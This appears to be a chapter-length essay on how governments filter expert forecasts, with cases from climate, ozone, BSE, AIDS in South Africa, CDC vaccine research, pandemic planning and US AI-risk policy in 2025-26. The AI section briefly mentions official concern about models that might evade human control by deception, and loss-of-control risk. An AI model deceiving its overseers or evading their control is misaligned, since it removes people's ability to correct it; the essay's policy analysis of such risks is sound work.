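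The commission then asked for a forecast covering only 30 years. That period suited everyone because it matches the length of a typical mortgage and the methods differ by only a few inches over it. The 31-inch disagreement came almost entirely from later decades. But the panel's original figure was also open to criticism, because choosing 39 inches from a range of 15 to 55 means deciding how much risk to accept, and scientists have no special authority over that decision. If the panel had published only the range, the legislature would have had to argue about the threshold.

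### Replacement: the Energy Department's report

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a climate report by five researchers whom the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had recruited. All five were known for doubting mainstream estimates of the danger from climate change. They concluded that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. On the same day, the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which was the basis for its vehicle emissions standards.

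The trouble with this second opinion was how the government obtained it. A government may reasonably want one, and dissenting scientists are sometimes right. But states, cities and environmental organisations say in a motion, quoted in Menton (2026), *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, that a federal court found the group had violated transparency law. They also call the authors "cherry-picked". Menton, a blogger who wants the repeal to stand, considers the authors top people in the field and the motion trivial. The department has since disbanded the group.

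The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026, but by then it said it was not relying on the report. One of its remaining arguments was that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile", and it supported this with a new analysis. The challengers complain that the agency had never disclosed the analysis's methods and data.

If regulating American cars would do little to limit warming, the threshold for regulating them would be higher, however dangerous warming is. So between the proposal and the final rule, the EPA moved part of its case from the probability of harm to the usefulness of acting. It changed its reasons but kept its conclusion, as one would expect if the commitment to repeal came first. However, agencies ask for public comments so that they can drop bad arguments, which could also explain the change.

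A coalition of 17 groups petitioned for review six days after the repeal, and the courts had issued no final ruling by early December 2026 (Johansson, 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). Environmental and health groups filed another suit in June over the procedure (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). If the judges uphold the repeal on legal grounds, they may never rule on the science.

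### Ozone: a deregulator signs a treaty

Ronald Reagan came to office promising to cut regulation, but his government helped negotiate one of the strictest environmental treaties of its time. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to halving their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and foams. The forecast behind the treaty was uncertain. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but researchers had not settled its cause when negotiations ended.

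Cost-benefit analysis helped the case for the Montreal Protocol on ozone. In a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites EPA estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the forecast was either right or entirely wrong, signing was justified when the chance of its being right exceeded 21 divided by 3,575, or 0.6%. An official who gave the EPA only a 1% chance of being right should still have signed. Much of the estimated benefit lay far in the future and depended on how economists value lives, but even if the benefit were a tenth as large, the threshold would have been only 6%.

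Substitutes kept down the cost of phasing out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded.

Not everyone in the administration agreed. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and sunscreen. But the case shows that a deregulatory government can accept a forecast that would justify regulation.

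The ozone case does not refute solution aversion, which also implies that people will accept a forecast more readily when the remedy is cheap. To distinguish solution aversion from an honest weighing of costs, a historian would need to know whether officials' belief in the ozone forecast rose when DuPont made its announcement. Their belief probably did rise in those years, but the discovery of the ozone hole and new leadership at the EPA came at about the same time and could also explain the rise.

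Sunstein cites estimates that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. On those estimates, Bush could have accepted all of the climate science and still rejected the treaty, but his staff edited the science anyway. They may have thought that voters would accept "the evidence is uncertain" more readily than "most of the benefits would go to other countries". Over the EPA's objections, they also insisted on an unsupported claim that Kyoto would destroy millions of American jobs.

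### The Himalayan glaciers: an alarming date gets through

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, reported in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. This was far too early, since glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt in a few decades at anything like the observed rates. The date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an interview with one glaciologist. The IPCC kept the passage even though reviewers of its draft had questioned it.

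Carelessness could explain all of this. The claim was a few lines in a volume of nearly a thousand pages, and the authors did not put it in their summary for policymakers. A British newspaper quoted a lead author as saying the team had hoped the date would push governments to act, but he denied saying it.

The IPCC's response to a later challenge is better evidence of filtering. In November 2009 India's environment ministry released a paper by a retired government geologist, who argued that the country's glaciers were not retreating abnormally. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The paper had weaknesses, but he could have treated it as a reason to check the IPCC's claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. Two months later, the IPCC withdrew the claim and expressed regret.

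An alarming forecast from a magazine interview passed through a campaign group and a UN review, but an equally weak reassuring claim might have done so too.

### A complete list

Most of these cases became famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often governments filter forecasts. If historians write up every suppressed assessment and ignore those that are delivered normally, ten notorious cases could come from a government that suppressed 5% of its assessments or from one that suppressed 90%.

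Unusually, anyone can list every edition of the National Climate Assessment. Each deadline in this table falls four years after the previous assessment or, for the first one, four years after the Act.

| Published | President | How late |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | Clinton | 6 years |
| May 2008 | George W. Bush | 3½ years |
| June 2009 | Obama | On time |
| May 2014 | Obama | 11 months |
| November 2018 | Trump | 6 months |
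| November 2023 | Biden | 1 year |

The longest delay to a National Climate Assessment came under Bill Clinton, whose vice-president, Al Gore, was among the best-known climate campaigners in American politics. Trump's first administration delivered its edition with less delay than Biden's did. Lateness alone is therefore a poor sign of ideology. Two events do stand out. The government produced the 2008 edition only after a court order, and in 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed all the authors, which no earlier administration had done.

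Even well-documented cases leave the motive uncertain. Cooney had spent his career in the oil industry, and his edits would look much the same whether he disliked regulation on principle or was loyal to his old employers. Either would be filtering, but the remedies differ. Rules on conflicts of interest might have kept a former lobbyist away from the drafts, but they would not have stopped an official who sincerely believed in small government.

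The evidence also depends on who disclosed and investigated the filtering. The public learned of Cooney's edits because a former official, Rick Piltz, released documents, and Congress obtained thousands more pages. The inquiry began under a Republican chairman, but control of the House changed hands before it finished, and the committee adopted the final report on a party-line vote, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2007). Filtering leaves less public evidence when staff keep quiet or the president's allies control the committees. To measure how common it is, a researcher would have to start with a complete list, as in the table, and trace what happened to every assessment on it, including routine ones that nobody tried to stop.

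## Case histories from science advice and public health

In the climate cases, the conflict was mostly between opposition to regulation and one kind of forecast. Governments have also mishandled expert warnings while trying to save money, protect farmers, defend a president's doctrine or limit vaccination. In one case, environmental caution conflicted with a reassuring forecast. In other cases, ideology explains very little. Like the climate cases, these famous episodes cannot show how often filtering happens.

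### An office that Congress closed to save money

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to warn its members about the probable effects, good and bad, of new technologies. Members had until then relied heavily on executive branch experts, who were often the ones asking for funding. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office, and its staff set out options without recommending any. In 23 years they produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

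Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 on a promise of smaller government. By March, Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the Office of Technology Assessment, intended to close it. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) put the office's budget at $21.97 million and its staff at 190. The House voted to move its work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million. An attempt to save the office in the Senate failed 54 to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The negotiators who settled the final bill then dropped the House plan.

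The main reason critics gave was duplication. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, said the office had good professionals but that the Congressional Research Service and Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the same work. Others complained that a report could take 18 months or more and arrive after the vote.

Some conservatives also thought the office was biased. They remembered its studies of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, in which it doubted that the technology would work. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office for its independence and quality control but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the shield.

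The evidence that Congress closed the office to save money is stronger than the evidence that it did so for revenge. Packard praised the staff he was dismissing. Two Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, tried to keep the work going on a smaller budget. The same Congress also cut House committee staff by about a third. Nobody seems to have closed the office to suppress a particular forecast.

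It may still have been filtering, because a commitment to smaller government can determine which assessments exist even if nobody dislikes their contents. That depends on whether other bodies were already doing the work. If they were, Congress lost little.

What Congress did after the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed suggests that the office's work was not redundant. Congress turned to the National Academies more often for a while, then returned to its previous pattern. It asked the GAO for one pilot assessment in 2002, and the GAO had produced 16 by 2019, or about one a year. OTA had published around 50 documents a year, though many were much shorter than a full assessment. In 2019 the GAO, on Congress's instructions, set up a new science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Congress would have had no reason to order a new office if OTA's work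 had been redundant.

Closing the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 saved $22 million a year. The office would have justified that budget by making $2.2 billion of federal spending 1% more effective. Nobody measured whether it did, and nobody can list the warnings it might have given Congress after 1995 because they were never written.

### Beef and the British agriculture ministry

In November 1986, British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. It spread through cattle feed that contained the remains of other cattle. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the farmers' prosperity and the safety of the people who ate their beef.

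In February 1989 a group of scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood advised that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. That November the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food, but officials tended to repeat the scientists' reassurance without the caveat. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

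On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people, causing a fatal brain disease called variant CJD. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain, most of them young.

The BSE Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded in its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) that officials sincerely thought the risk to humans was remote. It found that the ministry had not favoured farmers at the expense of consumers and that the government had not lied. It also found that officials were "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction" and that the campaign of reassurance that followed was a mistake.

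Independent scientists produced the low estimate, so the ministry's sympathies did not shape it. The filtering came later, when the ministry's fear of a panic changed what it passed on. The inquiry found that the government did not explain the possible danger to humans even to the people who had to enforce the precautions. Slaughterhouse workers who had heard that beef was safe had little reason to take care removing the last few inches of spinal cord, and in 1995 inspectors found pieces of it still attached to carcasses.

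The public also needed to know the small probability because families had a much lower threshold for acting on it than the ministry did. The ministry risked losing an industry if it warned people, so it would do so only if the probability of harm was high. A family could switch to chicken at almost no expense, so even a very low probability could justify the change. By rounding "remote" down to "safe", the government applied its own threshold to families' decisions about what to eat.

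Not everyone accepted Phillips's view that officials had acted out of fear of panic. A columnist in The Independent wondered whether he had grasped the politics of agriculture, since farmers had long been a key constituency of the governing Conservatives. If the problem was loyalty to farmers, it made sense to take food safety away from the ministry, as the government did in 2000 by opening the Food Standards Agency. But if it was fear of panic, officials in the new agency could make the same mistake.

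The fear was also reasonable. In August 2000, Ghani and colleagues calculated that the vCJD deaths so far were consistent with a final toll anywhere between 63 and 136,000. A newspaper that printed only the upper figure would have overstated the eventual toll by a factor of about 760.

### Mbeki and AIDS

By the late 1990s scientists could confidently forecast that most people with HIV would die of AIDS without antiretroviral drugs. South Africa had one of the world's largest epidemics. Thabo Mbeki, its president from 1999 to 2008, doubted that a virus alone could explain the epidemic. In 2000 he appointed a panel that included both orthodox scientists and dissidents who denied that HIV causes AIDS. He stressed poverty as a cause and thought the standard account drew partly on racist ideas about Africans.

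His government was slow to provide the drugs. A manufacturer offered free supplies of nevirapine, which reduces the risk that a mother will infect her baby at birth, but the health ministry restricted it to a few pilot sites until the Constitutional Court ordered wider use in July 2002. A national treatment programme started only in 2004.

Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated the loss of life from South Africa's delay in providing antiretroviral drugs. They compared the number of people who received the drugs from 2000 to 2005 with the number they judged the country could reasonably have treated, starting at 5% of those who needed treatment in 2000 and reaching 50% in 2005. Assuming each additional patient would have gained about 6.7 years of life, they put the loss at more than 330,000 lives, or 2.2 million years of life.

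*The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* reports an estimate for babies made with the same method. About 35,000 were born with HIV infections that could have been prevented, and they lost 1.6 million years of life, or about 46 years each. This brought the total to 3.8 million years.

The estimated loss depends heavily on the assumption that South Africa could have reached 50% antiretroviral coverage in 2005. It actually reached about 23%. If it could have managed only 40%, the shortfall for that year would be 17 points instead of 27, and the loss about a third smaller. But 50% looks modest beside the coverage in neighbouring Botswana (about 85%) and Namibia (71%) that year, although both have far smaller populations.

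Other researchers got similar results in different ways. Nicoli Nattrass used the Western Cape, a South African province that defied national policy and provided the drugs sooner. She calculated that about 343,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2007 if the whole country had kept pace with the province. With this comparison, she didn't have to guess what another country's health service could do, though the Western Cape was richer than most provinces.

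*Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends* used a later model, which estimated that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths in South Africa between 2000 and 2014. The number would have been 2.20 million if the country had moved swiftly to follow international guidelines and reached most diagnosed people. The difference of 480,000 includes deaths from the six years after Mbeki left office and from delays that any government might have had, so it does not measure his responsibility alone.

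Cost and staffing would have been good reasons for Mbeki's government to introduce HIV treatment slowly in 2000. The drugs were very expensive and had serious side effects, and clinics lacked the staff to monitor patients. These problems do not explain why the government restricted free nevirapine, although it would still have had to pay for testing and counselling. They also have no bearing on whether HIV causes AIDS. Mbeki could have accepted the science and said that the country could not yet afford the drugs. He questioned the science instead, as George W. Bush's staff did over climate change.

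Thabo Mbeki had grounds to be suspicious of the orthodox view of AIDS. The apartheid state had run a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, and drug companies stood to profit from that view. But by 2000 the AIDS dissidents had a poor record, so he should have discounted their claims too, rather than only those of the side he disliked.

### Vaccine research at the CDC

Since early 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, has answered to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded a prominent anti-vaccine group. Several studies its scientists had finished then appeared late in its own publications, or not at all.

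The clearest dispute over evidence concerns a study of the 2025–26 Covid-19 vaccine. The study had cleared the CDC's scientific review and was due to appear in the agency's journal, the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, in March 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, the acting director, stopped its publication because of its method, a test-negative design.

In this design, researchers look only at people who sought medical care with Covid-like symptoms, and compare those who tested positive with those who tested negative. Suppose a hospital has these patients (the numbers are invented):

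| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Tested positive | 100 | 900 |
| Tested negative | 200 | 900 |

The odds of being vaccinated are 100 to 900 for patients with Covid and 200 to 900 for the others. The first odds are half the second, so the researchers would conclude that the vaccine cut the risk of needing care for Covid by about 50%. Because everyone in the table went to hospital, the method removes much of the difference between people who see a doctor readily and people who don't.

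The study design can still produce biased results. Unvaccinated people may be more likely to have some immunity from a recent Covid infection, which would make the vaccine look worse than it is, while vaccinated people may be more careful about crowds, which could make it look better. Bhattacharya objected that it is "impossible to say which way the bias will go" (Stieber, 2026). Fiona Havers, a former CDC doctor, replied that the design deals with differences in who seeks care and that prior infection matters less now that so many Americans have had the virus (Stobbe, 2026, *CDC blocks release of study on COVID vaccine effectiveness*). She added that nobody at the health department had proposed a realistic and ethical alternative for yearly monitoring.

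According to CIDRAP's *CDC blocks publication of report showing COVID vaccine efficacy*, the CDC's journal had just published a flu vaccine study with the same test-negative design as the blocked Covid vaccine study. A design should be about as reliable for one vaccine as for another, so this is close to an ideal test for filtering. The method was the same, and the study of the politically sensitive vaccine was blocked. It is only one comparison, though, and Bhattacharya may not have looked at the flu study before it was published. If he rejected every test-negative study, including any that found the Covid vaccine useless, that would show that his objection is to the method.

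Officials also disagreed about what he had decided. In April he said that the journal was no place for such studies, an objection that no revision could have resolved. By June the agency's chief science officer, Althea Grant-Lenzy, was saying that the authors only needed to take time to address his concerns, according to the Associated Press' *COVID-19 vaccine study that was blocked from CDC journal is published elsewhere* (2026).

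Both said that the authors were free to publish elsewhere, and the study came out in *JAMA Network Open* on 23 June with its method unchanged, about three months late and without the CDC's endorsement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CDC's chief blocked a COVID vaccine study* (2026) reported that vaccination had reduced emergency and urgent care visits by 50% and hospital admissions by 55%. Michelle Barron, a co-author, thinks the findings did not suit Kennedy's agenda. The health department denied that it works from predetermined conclusions, and told ABC News, in *What to know about COVID-19 study that was finally published* (2026), that taking time over methods is better than risking an error.

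### A measles forecast and a pause

The CDC also has a group of forecasters, which it set up after the pandemic to predict outbreaks. In March 2025 they assessed the risk of catching measles as high in areas near outbreaks where vaccination rates were lagging. Staff had prepared an announcement that stressed vaccination. They then received an email saying that, after a discussion in the director's office, "leadership does not want to pursue putting this on the website", according to Texas Public Radio's *Why did the CDC shelve a warning about measles* (2025), an interview with the reporter who broke the story.

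The CDC said that the assessment contained nothing the public did not already know, and that it still recommended vaccination. This explanation may be true, since the finding would not have surprised a doctor. But a forecasting group that published only surprising findings would have to withhold most of the dangers it was sure of. The agency also told the reporter that vaccination was a personal decision and that people should know the risks as well as the benefits, which departed from its usual language and was close to Kennedy's. Nobody has shown that Kennedy took part in the decision not to publish.

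When the CDC withheld the assessment, fewer than 500 people in 19 states had caught measles. Between the start of 2025 and late July 2026, more than 4,850 people caught it and three died, according to ProPublica. The forecast was right, but these cases and deaths shouldn't be blamed on withholding it alone, because parents who refuse vaccines might have ignored it.

Vaccine scepticism cannot explain everything at the CDC. On Donald Trump's first full day back in office, the acting health secretary, Dorothy Fink, stopped all publications until a presidential appointee had reviewed them. The CDC's journal missed an issue for the first time since 1952, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration's Halt of CDC's Weekly Scientific Report Stalls Bird Flu Studies*. The stalled work included a study of whether 150 cattle vets had caught bird flu without knowing it. A spokesperson called this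 a short pause to let the new team set up a review process.

New governments often want to see what their agencies are about to publish, but this became a less believable explanation for the pause at the CDC's scientific journal as the pause began to lift. According to CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal*, officials said the administration kept refusing to release three finished studies on bird flu while ordering the journal to find something on the health risks of wildfires. A few days earlier, Trump had criticised California's Democratic governor over the fires there. A bird flu study of 150 veterinarians appeared in mid-February, about three weeks late, and reported signs of past infection in three of them. Bird flu has no obvious connection to deregulation or vaccine scepticism, so the delay looks more like a wish to control the news than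 the effect of ideology.

Political appointees had tried the same thing in 2020. Paul Alexander, an adviser at the health department, complained to the journal's editors that a report on a Covid outbreak at a summer camp read like an argument against reopening schools. The CDC kept the data but removed the remarks about their implications for schools. Alexander later described this to a colleague as "a victory nonetheless".

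A count of many decisions is better evidence than single incidents like these. Céline Gounder's *Pauses in CDC Vaccine Data Raise Concerns for Measles Surveillance* describes an audit of the CDC databases that had stopped updating in 2025. Nearly 90% of them dealt with vaccination or vaccine-preventable diseases. Only one had resumed by early December. The agency lost many staff that year, which could stall a database on any subject. Staff losses would produce this pattern only if the cuts fell mainly on people who worked on vaccines, and that unevenness would also need an explanation.

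### More than 100 committees

US agencies take advice from committees of outside scientists, which must represent a balance of views and usually meet in public. In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to cut these committees to reduce waste and promote innovation. The government closed more than 100 that year, according to a *Nature* analysis in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The health department closed 77, more than a quarter of its total, up from two the year before. The National Science Foundation closed 14 of 52 and NASA six of 11.

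As with OTA, a general effort to cut spending explains much of this. NASA closed committees on planetary science and astrophysics, among others, and an ideological motive for closing those two is hard to see. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run advisory panels at the National Institutes of Health, agrees that some committees outlive their purpose. The Energy Department merged six committees into one, which the physicist Persis Drell chairs, and a NASA official said that the agency still gets plenty of advice in other ways.

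The cost-cutting drive doesn't explain why the surviving committees became less open. The health department held 91 public committee meetings in 2025, compared with a yearly average of 255 over the previous ten years. Public meetings cost little because the members are volunteers, and outsiders learn from them what an agency has been told.

In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the panel that recommends vaccines, saying that they had conflicts of interest and acted as a rubber stamp for drug companies. Some of his replacements had a history of promoting doubts about vaccines. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the appointments because they probably broke the legal requirement for balance. The health department then rewrote the panel's charter to give more attention to vaccine risks.

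If the old members of the vaccine panel had conflicts of interest, the remedy was to appoint people without any, whatever they thought of vaccines. Choosing people who share the secretary's opinion does not address conflicts of interest. The panel worked largely from data that other scientists could check, so the choice is also not justified by the model by Migrow and colleagues, in which a leader may be right to drop politically distant experts.

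### An adviser who was too reassuring

Ministers and campaigners also reject advisers for finding too little danger. Britain's home secretary dismissed David Nutt, the chairman of his drugs advisers, for this reason in 2009. Environmental groups put the same kind of pressure on the European Commission.

Anne Glover, a Scottish biologist, became the first chief scientific adviser to the president of the European Commission in 2012. She said there was no substantiated case of a genetically modified (GM) crop harming human health, animal health or the environment. In July 2014 Greenpeace and eight other organisations wrote to ask the incoming president, Jean-Claude Juncker, to abolish her post. They argued that it gave one person too much influence out of public view, and complained that she had been one-sided about GM crops. The post ended that November.

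There is little evidence beyond the timing that the letter led to the end of Glover's job. The job was tied to the outgoing president, and new presidents often reorganise their office. In 2015 Juncker's Commission set up a group of seven scientific advisers, which met the campaigners' objection to relying on one person. If Juncker had wanted to silence scientists on GM crops, he failed, because in 2018 the new group advised that the EU's law on GM organisms was out of date and needed revision. The campaigners found this no more welcome than Glover's advice.

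The better evidence of filtering concerns the campaigners themselves. Greenpeace relies on the scientific consensus when it argues about climate change, so it needs a reason to give the consensus less weight on crops. One possible reason is that seed companies pay for much of the research on their own products, but that doesn't explain why independent scientists had reached the same conclusion. The groups also complained about secrecy. That complaint would apply equally to an adviser who shared their view of GM crops, and it would have been more convincing if they had also objected to such an adviser.

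### The pandemic that did not come

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of flu. Laboratories found that he and several other soldiers had a type of flu virus common in pigs. Scientists thought it was related to the virus that had killed over half a million Americans in 1918. David Sencer, the CDC's director, recommended vaccinating the entire population before the next winter. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would try, and asked Congress for $135 million.

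The virus did not spread beyond the base, and there was no pandemic. About 45 million people received the vaccine between October and December. Doctors then noticed that some of them were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, and the government stopped the programme. The vaccine had caused roughly one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in total, and some of those patients died. Sencer lost his job the following year.

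Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the episode for the next health secretary. They blamed specialists who were too confident in theories based on little evidence, and health officials who were eager to make their political superiors do the right thing. These officials were committed to preventive medicine, and some had been waiting for a chance to show what mass vaccination could do.

The forecast also came to sound more certain as it passed up through government. When Neustadt and Fineberg asked the scientific advisers afterwards, the advisers gave estimates of the chance of a pandemic that ran from about 2% to 20%. Nobody had shown the president those numbers. The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. In the climate cases, officials had instead weakened forecasts by changing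 "will" to "may".

Yet acting may have been reasonable. The previous flu pandemic, in 1968, had cost the United States around $3 billion, so if a vaccine could prevent half of such a loss, the programme was worth its price whenever the chance of a pandemic exceeded 135 divided by 1,500, or 9%. The advisers' estimates fell on both sides of that figure. (Counting a 1918-sized death toll would lower the threshold a great deal.)

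Suppose a government faced ten threats like this, each with a 10% chance of becoming a pandemic, and acted on all of them. It would spend $1.35 billion and expect to prevent one loss of $1.5 billion. The policy would narrowly pay for itself, but nine of the ten programmes would look like blunders, and officials judged on each outcome would learn to do nothing.

The sum leaves out some harms. People who have lived through several false alarms will reasonably pay less attention to the next alarm, which weakens the response to a real pandemic. The 450 people with paralysis had been healthy, and most voters would count their paralysis differently from an illness that the government failed to prevent.

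Neustadt and Fineberg's most useful criticism was that Ford decided more than he had to. He could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited for a second outbreak before giving it to anyone. Sencer's answer was that flu can cross the country faster than clinics can vaccinate people. But no outbreak appeared over the summer or in the southern hemisphere's winter. A 10% forecast should have fallen much lower by October, but nobody had decided in advance what evidence would stop the programme.

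### Britain's plan for the wrong disease

Before 2020, Britain's government ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks to the country and had a plan for one. In its 2017 public risk register, it estimated that a flu pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people and an outbreak of a new infectious disease up to 100. By the end of 2023, about 235,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with Covid-19 on their death certificates.

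In July 2024, Heather Hallett, the judge who leads the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in her first findings that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, dealt with flu, and assumed that the virus would spread whatever the government did, so planners had given little thought to stopping it. She also found that "groupthink" often undermined the advice to ministers. Scientific advisers lacked the freedom to express differing views, and ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did not challenge what they heard.

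This mistake can be explained without ideology. Officials of every political persuasion had planned for flu because the last four pandemics in their records had been flu. Coronaviruses had caused two frightening outbreaks, SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012, but Britain had seen very few cases of either. Planners who generalised from their own country's experience would have made the same mistake under any government.

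Politics probably affected how well the country could carry out its plans. Trade unions and doctors' representatives told the inquiry that years of spending cuts had weakened the health service, and Hallett agreed that it was running close to capacity in normal times. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from pandemic work, and officials had still not finished most of the improvements that a 2016 flu exercise had shown were needed. These choices about spending and priorities may have been bad, but an official could make all of them without lowering the forecast.

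In her second main report, in November 2025, Hallett examined decisions during the pandemic and said the government did "too little, too late". She cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives in England's first wave. She blamed much of this on slowness, a chaotic culture in Downing Street and a failure to grasp how fast the virus was spreading.

Boris Johnson's decision in September 2020 is harder to classify. Government scientists were about to recommend a short lockdown, and Johnson, the prime minister, arranged to hear from several outside scientists, including prominent critics of lockdowns and a supporter. He did not order the lockdown. His opponents thought he was looking for advice that suited his libertarian views. But Hallett criticised earlier ministers for hearing too few opinions, and Johnson was hearing more. To know which he was doing,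 we would need to know whether he would also have consulted critics if his own scientists had recommended lifting restrictions.

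## How the US government handled AI risk assessments in 2025 and 2026

Nobody knows yet how the AI risk forecasts that US officials received in 2025 and 2026 will turn out, so for now we can judge only how the officials treated them. For BSE and AIDS, by contrast, we know roughly how many people died after governments mishandled warnings.

### Repeal, Paris and a new name

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies developing the most powerful AI models to give the government the results of their safety tests. His officials focused on models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that might evade human control by deception. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to run its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the institute early access to their models, and late that year the institute and its British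 counterpart published joint tests of models from both companies.

The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025. The first International AI Safety Report, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, came out nine days later. The repeal therefore fulfilled an existing commitment and can't have been a response to the report. It also doesn't show what Trump's officials believed about the dangers, because an official could take the dangers seriously and still object to the order's reporting requirements.

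The experts had written their report for a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, but said this did not mean dropping all safety concerns. He spoke almost entirely about the drawbacks of acting and gave no estimate of the danger.

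Vance's one argument about whom to believe was that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, the government should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This source discounting is reasonable, since a giant company can afford compliance lawyers that its smaller rivals can't. But the International AI Safety Report was written mostly by academics with no market to protect, so the argument gave him no reason to discount it.

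Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left the same month. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. That brief excludes forecasts of harms that nobody can demonstrate yet, even if the forecasts are well founded.

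The AI Action Plan, which followed in July, was more open to forecasts of AI risk than its section on red tape suggests. Trump's officials wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and nuclear weapons. They told CAISI to work with developers to test for these risks. They also called for research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them, and for published evaluations of Chinese models.

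A government committed to deregulation accepted a forecast of danger and put an agency to work on it, six months after abolishing compulsory reporting about the same kinds of danger. The remedy had changed, but nothing suggests that the officials' estimate of the danger had. For weapons and cyberattacks, at least, this looks like an honest dispute about the remedy rather than solution aversion. We can't say the same about loss of control, because the officials never stated how likely they thought it was. In February 2026, the United States did not join the governments backing the second International AI Safety Report, according to the report's chairman, Yoshua Bengio.

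### Claude Mythos and the banks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company did not release it to the public, but gave a limited group of organisations access so that they could look for flaws before attackers did.

That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting to warn them about the model, according to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the model was "very powerful" and that some banks had better cybersecurity than others.

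The administration was not inclined to trust Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of frightening people to win regulations that suited it. Early in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Bessent nevertheless acted on Anthropic's claims about its own model. He did not have to take the company's word, because other organisations were using the model and could see what it found.

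The Commerce Department hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Chris Fall replaced him. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help him manage the centre.

The centre was also taking on more work. On 5 May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and described them as a sharp change from an earlier approach that put speed first.

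Trump was due to sign an order on the review of new models on 21 May, with technology executives in attendance, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied him against the order.

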